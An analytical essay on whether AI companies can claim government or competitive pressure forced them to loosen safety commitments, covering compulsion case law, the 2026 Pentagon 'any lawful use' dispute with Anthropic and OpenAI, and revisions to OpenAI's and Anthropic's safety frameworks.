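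The other decision, *GEO Group v. Menocal*, concerned a private immigration detention centre in Colorado. GEO made detainees clean the common areas without pay or face up to 72 hours of solitary confinement, and it paid them $1 a day for other work. GEO said its contract with the immigration authorities had directed both policies. The trial judge read the contract and found that it directed neither, and that GEO had "far exceeded its contractual obligations", according to the opinion on FindLaw.

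GEO appealed before trial, claiming it shared the government's immunity from being sued. In February 2026 all nine justices agreed it could not appeal yet. The rule in *Yearsley* gives a contractor a defence to argue in court but does not exempt it from trial. The Court sent the case back, and GEO can raise the issue again on appeal if it loses.

### Pressure without an order

Officials often pressure companies without ordering them to do anything. Two 2024 Supreme Court decisions deal with such pressure, although in both cases the plaintiffs had been harmed by a company's decision and were suing officials.

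In *NRA v. Vullo*, the National Rifle Association (NRA) accused New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, of pressing insurers to drop it because of its support for gun rights. It alleged that she told the insurance market Lloyd's in private that she would overlook other violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. She had also published letters urging insurers and banks to consider the "reputational risks" of such customers. The Supreme Court unanimously held that, if the allegations were true, she violated the NRA's freedom of speech. Officials may try to persuade a company, but they may not threaten it to punish or suppress someone's views. To tell the difference, courts consider the official's wording and tone, whether the official has power over the company, whether the company understood the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences.

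Forced and chosen conduct were harder to separate in *Murthy v. Missouri*. Two states and five social media users accused federal officials of pressing platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Court dismissed the case six to three without deciding whether the officials had coerced anyone. It held that the plaintiffs had not shown that officials, rather than the platforms, were responsible for restricting their posts. The platforms had begun restricting such material before much of the pressure, had "independent incentives to moderate content", and kept enforcing their rules after the pressure eased. The dissenters thought at least one user had shown a clear enough link between White House pressure on Facebook and the restrictions on her posts.

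The two cases show that an official's coercion and a company's choice are separate issues. If an official unlawfully threatens a company that was already going to do what the official wanted, the official has still done wrong, but the company can't honestly say that the threat forced its decision. A company that gives in to an unlawful threat has still made a choice if it could lawfully have refused.

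### Four questions to ask about a claim of compulsion

No court uses one test for all these cases, but four questions recur. Contract lawyers ask similar questions about force majeure clauses, which excuse a party when events outside its control prevent it from performing.

1. Was the conduct required, or only permitted or encouraged? The CIF could be punished for conduct that Italian law had merely made easier.
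2. Was there a lawful alternative? The vitamin C judges disagreed about whether the manufacturers could have resigned and set their own prices.
3. Did the company object or warn? A military supplier that hides a known danger from the government loses the Boyle defence.
4. Did the company go further than required? GEO lost before the trial judge because its contract did not call for the work policies it adopted.

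Suppose a security agency orders an AI company not to publish the result of one test, which measured its model's ability to attack power grids. The company stops publishing any test results, stops showing them to outside reviewers and disbands the team that ran the tests. It tells the public that national security rules left it no choice.

The order required the company to withhold only one result from publication. The company chose to withhold the others, which it could lawfully have published, and it could have asked whether reviewers with security clearance might see the restricted one. Closing the team was also the company's choice, because the order did not concern testing. The company's letters to the agency would show whether it asked for a narrower order, accepted this one without comment, or suggested it in the first place.

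Some of these answers matter more than others. A company that had no lawful alternative was compelled even if it never complained. Its objections are mainly evidence of what it wanted, and they can be insincere, as Chancellor Schmidt's public reluctance at Bonn was. A private warning before the decision is better evidence than a public complaint afterwards, and a lawsuit like Anthropic's against the Pentagon is better still because it is costly. But a company can object sincerely and still have a choice, as Apple did over Siri AI.

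Answering the questions also does not establish whether the company would have made the same change without the demand. The trial judge in the vitamin C case thought that the manufacturers did not need to be compelled, because higher prices were in their own interest, but the appeal court considered this largely irrelevant. A company can pass the test just as easily if it welcomed the order.

### Judging without a court's powers

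Courts can answer these questions because they can order people to hand over documents and testify under oath. The vitamin C judges had minutes of the meetings where the manufacturers discussed prices, and an executive had to answer questions about what he had been free to charge. The judge in the GEO case could read the contract. Employees and customers of an AI company usually have only its announcement, in which the company may not even name who made the demand.

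Without the text of the demand, outsiders often cannot tell whether it required the change or the company did more than it had to. They may still find lawful alternatives, for instance by looking at what competitors did. Objections and warnings are the hardest to check, since most are in private letters.

Outsiders can, however, copy the way courts assign the burden of proof. A defendant who claims foreign sovereign compulsion has to prove it. By the same rule, an AI company that says a government forced it to weaken a commitment, but produces no order, statute or contract term, has not established its excuse, though the excuse may still be true.

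This rule can be harsh when a demand is secret. In 1958 the Supreme Court excused a Swiss company for withholding some documents a court had ordered it to produce, because handing them over might have exposed it to criminal penalties in Switzerland. An AI company under a secrecy order may likewise be unable to publish the document that would clear it. But courts examine how real the danger is. In 1968 an appeals court made a bank comply with a subpoena because its risk of paying damages abroad was "slight and speculative". An AI company that cites secrecy should therefore at least be able to say which law prevents it from publishing the demand, unless that too is secret.

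Even full access to documents may not settle who was responsible. The record in *Murthy* was more than 26,000 pages long, and the justices still disagreed about whether it connected the officials' pressure to the platforms' decisions. The judges in the vitamin C case disagreed about what the same regulations and minutes meant, about 16 years after the lawsuit began.

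## The Pentagon's demand for any lawful use and how companies answered it

In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded that several AI companies let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to give up two restrictions, and the government tried to cut it off from federal business. OpenAI accepted the "any lawful use" wording and negotiated limits to go with it.

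### What the Pentagon asked for

In a January 9, 2026 memo to senior officials, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out a new AI strategy that committed the department to models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (Department of War, 2026). He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

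The memo gave orders to officials, not to companies. A company would face the demand only when negotiating a contract, as a condition of sale it could refuse. If it agreed, it would give up every restriction stricter than the law. For example, if no law stops the military from buying records of where Americans' phones have been and having an AI model analyse them, a company whose usage policy prohibits this would have to lift the prohibition for the Pentagon.

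Officials had begun making the demand before the memo. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI all agreed in 2025 to develop military prototypes (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions before its model Claude could join GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

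Anthropic therefore also loosened its rules under pressure. By January 2026, its terms for military users were already less strict than those for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. The dispute was over this usage policy, not Anthropic's safety framework, which the company rewrote the same week the talks collapsed.

### The threats against Anthropic

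Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the two bans in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Anthropic was thus objecting to the standard of lawfulness itself, since a use may be lawful just because legislators never imagined it. Amodei also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

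Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. In the undisputed account that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California relied on, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses", and made two threats:

- He would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and stop the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies from working with it. Congress created this label for cases in which an adversary might sabotage military systems.
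- Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

The threats are hard to reconcile, because the designation implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security, while an order under the Defense Production Act implies that it is essential. A valid order could have compelled Anthropic to drop its restrictions, because keeping them would have broken the law. Hegseth instead carried out the designation, which punished Anthropic for keeping its restrictions but did not make keeping them illegal.

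Amodei refused on February 26, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on March 3. Even so, Michael sent Amodei updated contract language on the morning of March 4 and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

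That email suggests that the Pentagon was willing to accept less than it demanded publicly. Hegseth had written that his position would never waver, yet his negotiator was still trading drafts with a company that had rejected it. We can't tell how much Michael would have conceded, since no agreement followed. But if a company had given up both bans and then said the Pentagon would accept nothing less, the record would not have supported that claim.

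The Pentagon also had a serious argument. Michael later told the court that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its bans, but that officials would have had to call the company in real time to get one. A commander under attack can hardly wait for a supplier's permission. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that the military faces uncertainty if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. Even so, a supplier that bans a lawful use is making a decision the military thinks it should make itself.

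### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit appeals court refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

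On August 27, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic, holding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech, given it no chance to respond beforehand, and misapplied the supply chain law. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Nobody disputed that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government's remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because the company had criticised the government in the press.

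The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way in the parallel case on September 25, by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating continued use of Claude as a security risk. At the May hearing, the same two judges had suggested that unpredictable AI tools and a distrusted vendor were reason enough to do so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Lin gave unpredictability no weight because every supplier's models are unpredictable.

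On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse expected the full court to rehear it, because since 2018 that court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

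Neither court held that Anthropic had to accept the Pentagon's terms. Judge Lin wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free" to choose its AI supplier, and Anthropic was free not to sell. The judges disagreed about how severely the government could punish Anthropic for refusing.

The punishment was also narrower than Hegseth had announced. His post barred military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". In court, government lawyers said contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and even to write military software, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. By April, senior White House officials were talking to Amodei about working together on Mythos, Anthropic's new model.

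Anthropic could not have known this when it had to decide. It told the D.C. Circuit that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Its agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached its agreement for classified systems on February 27, the day of Anthropic's deadline. It published extracts the next day and announced additions on March 2. The table lists the terms in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The last column is an interpretation of the published wording, and unpublished terms might change that interpretation.

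| Subject | What the terms rule out | Who could loosen the limit |
|---|---|---|
| General use | Anything outside "all lawful purposes", operational requirements and established safety protocols | Congress, the courts and, for its own protocols, the Pentagon |
| Autonomous weapons | The model independently directing them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | The Pentagon, where only its own policy requires this |
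| Other high-stakes decisions | The model taking decisions that need a human's approval under the same rules | The Pentagon, where only its own policy requires this |
| Testing | Using AI in autonomous or semi-autonomous systems without rigorous testing, under Directive 3000.09 of January 2023 | Only OpenAI and the Pentagon together, if the 2023 version stays binding |
| Intelligence work | "Unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with" listed laws, orders and directives | Congress, the president and the Pentagon, for the rules that each controls |
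| Domestic law enforcement | Anything that the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts military policing, and other laws do not permit | Congress |
| Domestic surveillance (added March 2) | Intentional surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies | Unclear, because the clause begins "Consistent with applicable laws" |
| Intelligence agencies (announced March 2) | Use by Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) | Nobody, without a new agreement with OpenAI |

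The March 2 additions made a real difference. The original surveillance clause prohibited only "unconstrained" monitoring, so it might have allowed monitoring with modest constraints, and it did not mention data bought from companies. The new clause explicitly covers bought data. The exclusion of the intelligence agencies is even firmer, because the Pentagon cannot remove it by changing a rule.

OpenAI also announced three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions. The contract language is narrower. The red line on weapons has no exceptions, but the contract clause applies only where some rule already requires human control. If no rule requires it for a certain kind of drone, the clause doesn't stop the model from directing that drone. The clause on high-stakes decisions has the same gap, so OpenAI has to rely on something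 other than these clauses to keep its red lines in those cases.

### Whether OpenAI's limits are better protected

OpenAI answered that it relies on technology and people as well as a contract. Its models run only in the cloud, where OpenAI operates its own "safety stack" of filters and monitoring software and can update the classifiers that detect prohibited uses. OpenAI staff with security clearance work alongside the military, and the company can terminate the contract if the government violates it. OpenAI contrasted this with other AI companies that had removed safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies. It said its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's.

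OpenAI had a point about enforcement. Judge Lin found that Anthropic's two bans were purely contractual. The company couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts or enforce the bans technically, and would have had to trust the Pentagon to obey them. A supplier that runs the model itself has a much better chance of noticing a violation.

OpenAI also argued that fully autonomous weapons would need "edge deployment", meaning the model would run on a device in the field, such as a drone. Its cloud-only agreement doesn't allow that. This is a practical obstacle for weapons that have to work without a connection, but it does less to stop a model in a data centre from selecting targets for weapons elsewhere. To prevent that, OpenAI would depend on its safety stack and the clause about human control.

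The safety stack might also conflict with the contract. If the Pentagon may use the model for "all lawful purposes", it could object when OpenAI's filters block a lawful request. OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over the stack, but the published clauses include neither this discretion nor a way to settle such a dispute. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. He is not a neutral judge, because his company was losing the Pentagon as a customer and he wrote the memo on the day its rival OpenAI made the deal.

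The Pentagon had wanted fewer refusals. Biddle obtained a version of an OpenAI contract that expanded the 2025 prototype agreement and called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said this was a draft and that the Pentagon had removed the wording at OpenAI's request. But the journalists had asked only for final contracts, and a government lawyer at first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after the journalists had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation.

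If OpenAI's account is right, it refused part of what the Pentagon wanted and still got its contract, which would be further evidence that the demand was negotiable. If the lawyer's first answer was right, OpenAI accepted a term that could weaken the safety stack its argument depends on. Outsiders cannot tell which is right from the extracts OpenAI chose to publish.

### A limit that can move

A limit defined by law prohibits only what the law prohibits, and it can change when the law changes or when officials interpret the law differently. Government lawyers might decide, for example, that analysing a million people's purchases is not "monitoring" if no human looks at the results. The people who make such decisions may also be the ones who want to use the model, and they may never publish their reasoning.

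Definitions cause the same problem for weapons. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) calls the lack of agreement about what counts as an autonomous weapon a critical gap. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon policy that OpenAI cites, sets no specific protocols for testing AI, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. People can therefore disagree about what "rigorous" testing of an AI model involves, even while the directive's 2023 text applies.

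OpenAI anticipated part of this criticism. It said that the contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", so that later changes would not loosen its limits. Of the published clauses, only the one on testing clearly supports this, because it gives the directive's date. The clause on human control has no date, so a Pentagon lawyer could argue that "Department policy" means whatever the policy is when the military uses the model. OpenAI could reply that both sides understood otherwise, and its public statement from February would support this.

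Even if both sides agreed that the law as it stood in February 2026 governs the contract, they could still disagree about what that law permitted. A ban on a named activity has less of this problem, although people can argue about the meaning of "mass surveillance" too.

### Google and xAI

Google and xAI also had prototype agreements from 2025, and Biddle reported that the Pentagon wanted to expand such agreements, including to its classified networks. Hegseth's memo covered all AI contracts, so officials had to seek the same "any lawful use" language from both companies by July 8. OpenAI had also asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every AI company.

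We cannot tell from the orders to officials what Google or xAI signed in 2026. A company could accept the standard wording alone or add limits to it, as OpenAI did, and the resulting safeguards would be very different. Hegseth's remark that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns is weak evidence that they accepted the wording alone, because he made it while pressing Anthropic to give way and had good reason to make the company feel isolated. So we can compare Anthropic and OpenAI in detail, but we cannot say whether Google or xAI conceded more than OpenAI did.

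Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, according to court records listed by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

### The June memorandum and what followed

On June 5, President Trump made the Pentagon's position policy for all national security agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives them three instructions that affect suppliers' safeguards.

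- They must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can prevent the use of an AI system their missions depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.
- They must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. An agency can grant exceptions of up to a year.
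- The defence secretary must update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by September 3, and review it every year.

Many people saw the instruction on ending contracts as a response to the Anthropic dispute, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. But the instruction on disabling and modifying systems threatens OpenAI's safeguards more than Anthropic's. Anthropic had no technical control over a model once it was installed. OpenAI runs its model in the cloud, filters requests and can change the filters. That control could count as an ability to prevent or degrade the model's use, and so could OpenAI's right to terminate the contract.

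OpenAI might keep its safety stack by getting the government's approval for each material change, but this would give the government a say in what the stack blocks. If agencies put this instruction into OpenAI's contract and OpenAI then gave up control of its filters, it could cite a genuine demand. It would still have to explain why it stayed in the contract, since it had presented that control as a reason for signing.

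The memorandum also bars the agencies from unlawful surveillance and says that commanders and agency heads remain responsible for respecting Americans' privacy. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC dismissed such references as lip service. They do at least name who is responsible. But a ban on unlawful surveillance does not address Anthropic's complaint, which was about surveillance that the law fails to prohibit.

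The order to update Directive 3000.09 bears on OpenAI's claim that later changes will not loosen its limits. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) that the update could radically change how the United States approaches AI in war. The update was still pending on July 24, when Tan wrote about it. A new version would test OpenAI's claim only if it permitted something the old one forbade, the Pentagon wanted to use OpenAI's model for it, and OpenAI objected. All of this could happen on classified systems without the public hearing about it.

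The military's interest in autonomous weapons has meanwhile grown, which gives the Pentagon more reason to ask suppliers for models that can direct weapons. On September 30 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of November 30 set October 1, 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating.

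It may also become harder to find out what the Pentagon asks for. On November 20 Trump ordered federal contractors to tell the White House immediately if Congress requests information about their communications or work with the executive branch. They must withhold communications that officials consider privileged, as Crowell & Moring explained. An AI company that weakened a safeguard and blamed the Pentagon could then tell Congress, perhaps truthfully, that it was not allowed to hand over the demand. If the excuse were false, the company would be less likely to be exposed.

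### Was either company forced?

The four questions that courts ask about compulsion show fairly clearly that both companies had a choice, even though refusing was very expensive. The Pentagon's demand was a condition of sale, which Hegseth backed with a penalty against Anthropic. Refusing was lawful, as Anthropic proved by doing it. OpenAI's leaders had just watched Anthropic receive the threats, but they could still have refused.

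Anthropic objected early, privately and in detail, then accepted the penalty and sued. This is about as strong as evidence of sincere resistance gets, but it concerns only the two bans Anthropic kept, and the company gave up most of its other military restrictions in the talks. As far as is known, it conceded less than the Pentagon asked, so it made no extra concessions that the Pentagon's demand could be used to excuse.

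OpenAI's objections are harder to assess. It told the government that it opposed Anthropic's designation, and it says it had the "minimal refusal rates" wording removed. Its published terms also concede no more than the Pentagon demanded, since they allow all lawful uses with some limits added.

OpenAI did not use the Pentagon as cover. It could have offered the excellent excuse that the government would have ruined it too for refusing. Instead it said that the military needs strong AI models and that it wanted to calm the conflict between the government and the AI companies. The second reason concerns outside pressure, but OpenAI presented it as a reason for choosing to sign and didn't claim it had to. Critics could therefore attack the decision as OpenAI's own.

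Critics can still accuse OpenAI of making its limits sound firmer than they are, since its red lines have no exceptions and the corresponding contract clauses do. That misrepresents how much the company conceded, whereas using outside demands as cover misrepresents who made it concede. Publishing the whole contract would expose both faults.

### How "lawful" can pass later decisions to the government

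The wording OpenAI accepted could make it easier for a company to use the government as an excuse later. Suppose an AI company signs a contract for all lawful uses. A year later the Pentagon loosens a policy, and the military begins using the company's model in ways many people find alarming. The company has changed nothing, so it has no decision to announce and no revised terms to publish. If a journalist asks, it can truthfully reply that the use is lawful and that the government decides what is lawful.

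This is an example of what Hood called a policy strategy. Bartling and Fischbacher's measure of responsibility shows how large the effect could be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of the alarming use is 2% before the company signs anything. We can compare two contracts.

| Contract | What raises the chance from 2% to 10% | What raises it from 10% to 100% | Company's share of responsibility |
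|---|---|---|---|
| All lawful uses | The company signs | The Pentagon changes its policy and begins the use | 8 of 98 points, or about 8% |
| A named ban on the use | The Pentagon changes its policy | The company agrees to lift the ban, and the use begins | 90 of 98 points, or about 92% |

The use is the same under either contract, and the company could have prevented it under both. With a named ban, the Pentagon has to come back and ask, and the company has to say yes while people are watching. The company gives that consent in advance when it signs a lawful-use contract, before anyone knows exactly what the consent will cover.

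The 8% figure assumes that the policy change was a surprise. If everyone could see it coming, signing would raise the chance much more. If signing raised it from 2% to 60%, for example, the company's share would be 58 of 98 points, or about 59%. OpenAI signed seven weeks after Hegseth told his department to remove barriers to military AI, so it could foresee that some rules would loosen. Its effort to tie the contract to the rules in force in February suggests that it did.

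The argument for leaving such decisions to the government is a reasonable one. Voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of an AI company, and OpenAI said that AI companies must work closely with the democratic process. The argument is strongest for limits that Congress sets in public and courts enforce. It is weaker for a directive that the defence secretary can rewrite alone, or for a secret legal opinion, because voters can't judge decisions they don't know about.

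A company that accepts the argument can still take responsibility for that choice by saying which uses it expects the contract to permit and announcing when a change in the rules has widened them. If it later says that the law obliged it to allow a use, it will be using the government as cover, because the law only permitted the use and the company agreed by contract to allow it.

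## Rivals and political climate as reasons for rewriting safety frameworks

The Pentagon made a demand that companies could accept or refuse, but OpenAI and Anthropic have also loosened their safety frameworks when nobody had ordered them to, citing what competitors might do or what governments had failed to do. Neither reason forces a company to abandon a commitment, but either can make one harder to keep.

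### OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) introduced a clause on rivals that release dangerous models without comparable safeguards. Two of the clause's four conditions limit how far OpenAI can lower its own safeguards in response. Lowering them must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and they must stay more protective than the rival's.

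The condition about overall risk is easier to meet than it sounds, because the rival has already raised the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival's unprotected model raises the yearly chance of a serious biological attack from 1% to 3%. If OpenAI then releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, the chance rises only to 3.2%, because attackers gain little they could not already get. If OpenAI had released the same model first, it would have caused most of the two-point rise. The model is equally dangerous in both cases, but its contribution looks about ten times smaller when the rival releases first.

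The promise to stay more protective than the rival sets a minimum that can fall as the rival's safeguards weaken. Suppose two careful companies have safeguards that score 8 out of 10 and a careless one scores 4. Under a clause like OpenAI's, both careful companies can drop to 5 without breaking their rules, and if the careless company later drops to 2, they can drop to 3. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) warned that such terms could let standards weaken across the industry. It found that Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic also measured some risks or safeguards against what competitors did. It also noted the opposing argument of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with less protection.

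OpenAI's clause was still in force in September 2026, when *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) found no version of the framework newer than April 2025. OpenAI had decided in August to revise the framework, so the clause may not last. OpenAI is not known to have used the clause, and using it would have required a public acknowledgement. When its model Astra reached the Critical threshold, OpenAI judged its own safeguards sufficient, so it did not need the clause to justify the release.

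Outsiders can examine a rival's released model more easily than a secret government demand. Independent testers could check a claim that the model was dangerous and poorly protected, but they would have more trouble checking OpenAI's judgement that lowering its own safeguards added little risk.

### What Anthropic removed and added

In the 2023 first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pause training or delay releases whenever its ability to build more powerful models outran its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. It softened this promise in version 2.0, in October 2024. If required safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would act promptly to reduce the risk until they were. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's changelog. In version 2.2, Anthropic still promised to pause training if a new model became too capable for the security protecting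 it.

Anthropic dropped that promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24. The policy separates the safeguards the company plans to adopt whatever others do from stronger ones it recommends for the whole industry. For example, Anthropic recommends that if AI systems can automate the work of large research teams, all leading developers should have security able to resist very well-resourced attackers. At that stage, Anthropic itself plans to pursue ambitious security research, log and analyse its critical development work, test its models' behaviour and publish the results.

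Anthropic's rewrite of its safety framework weakened what the company had promised to do about more dangerous future models. Williams and Freund pointed out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it did not lower any safeguard already in place.

Version 2 already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to regulate. Version 3.0 replaces this exception with an appendix on competitors. It starts from weaker safeguards than Version 2 did and promises stronger ones if rivals are careful or if Anthropic has a clear lead.

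| Situation | Version 2 | Version 3.0, for highly capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Required safeguards or an equivalent, otherwise a pause | Delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| All competitors with such models have strong safeguards | The same | Delay if necessary to match them |
| One competitor goes ahead without them | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if it admits the risk and lobbies for regulation | No promise to delay |
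| Anthropic cannot tell what competitors are doing | Required safeguards or an equivalent, otherwise a pause | Anthropic uses its best judgement |

A single careless competitor releases Anthropic from its promise to match the others. Anthropic says it fears a close race that includes such a competitor, but it has not promised to delay anything in that situation.

Anthropic also took on new duties. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. If it goes ahead with a model partly because the model adds little to the risk from competitors, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals, which are not "hard commitments", and grades itself on them. Williams and Freund valued both documents but noted that the documents rely largely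 on Anthropic's own reporting, since the policy requires outside review of Risk Reports only in narrow circumstances.

Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026 without restoring the promise to pause. In April it added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in situations the appendix does not cover, which commits it only to considering a pause. Later that month it increased oversight by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

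Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also revised the threshold for automated research. Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed if AI greatly sped up research but other factors kept the overall rate of progress constant. It argued that progress would then probably continue at the same rate rather than accelerate. The new version also requires Anthropic to disclose, in general terms, when it has removed material from a public Risk Report.

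### Three reasons, none of them an order

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite:

- Its danger thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either.
- The political climate had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, and safety had gained little attention at the federal level.
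- Some safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a report by the research institute RAND, which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

Ambiguous thresholds are a measurement problem, not outside pressure, and Anthropic had reported the problem before the rewrite. On February 10 it concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later it removed that threshold and kept only a higher one. The ambiguity was a good reason to look for better thresholds but a weaker one to stop promising safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic had faced the same uncertainty about biological weapons and applied the stricter safeguards anyway.

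Anthropic could have kept its promise despite the political climate, which was not uniformly hostile. In the same announcement, Anthropic credited policies like its own with helping to shape new laws in California, New York and the European Union. Williams and Freund argued that if the problem is that companies cannot act alone, Anthropic should by its own logic push harder for regulation. According to a CNN report carried by CP24, Anthropic had recently given $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Because it required spending money, the donation is better evidence of Anthropic's sincerity than a complaint about the political climate.

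The difficulty of building the safeguards is a good reason not to promise them by a fixed date, but it does not explain why Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Under the old policy, Anthropic was supposed to stop if it could not protect a model well enough. It could still have done so, but the pause might have lasted for years while competitors carried on.

Anthropic argued that such a pause could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported. This is a serious argument, but it concerns the downsides of keeping the promise. It also assumes that Anthropic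 would use its position at the frontier better than its competitors would.

The argument was also about the future, as Anthropic wrote that the situation it described "has not yet arisen". Version 2 of its policy let it lower its safeguards only if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent protection. Amending the policy gave Anthropic more freedom than this exception did, without requiring it to show that any competitor had met this condition. OpenAI could do the same, because the four conditions on its clause about rivals don't apply if it rewrites the framework.

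According to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. That claim proved too strong in 2026, when OpenAI held back its largest training run for part of August and Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. Neither was a years-long halt to training, so the two executives may still be right that no single developer could sustain one.

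Anthropic mostly took responsibility for the rewrite. It said it was "choosing" to restructure the policy, and its chief executive and board approved the new version unanimously, according to the summary of TIME's report in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. Its statement that it "cannot commit" to the stronger safeguards on its own goes too far, since it had such a commitment in place for more than two years. But it never said that a competitor or a government had forced the change, so the main change is not a case of using outside demands as cover.

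However, Anthropic's reasons do not explain every part of the rewrite equally well. In version 2.2, Anthropic had promised to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. It dropped this promise without mentioning it in the announcement, and neither competitors nor politicians would have stopped it from keeping a list. It also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its risk categories without explanation. Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic may have come to think these risks unlikely to be catastrophic. That would be a reasonable ground for the change, but it is unrelated to the outside conditions Anthropic cited.

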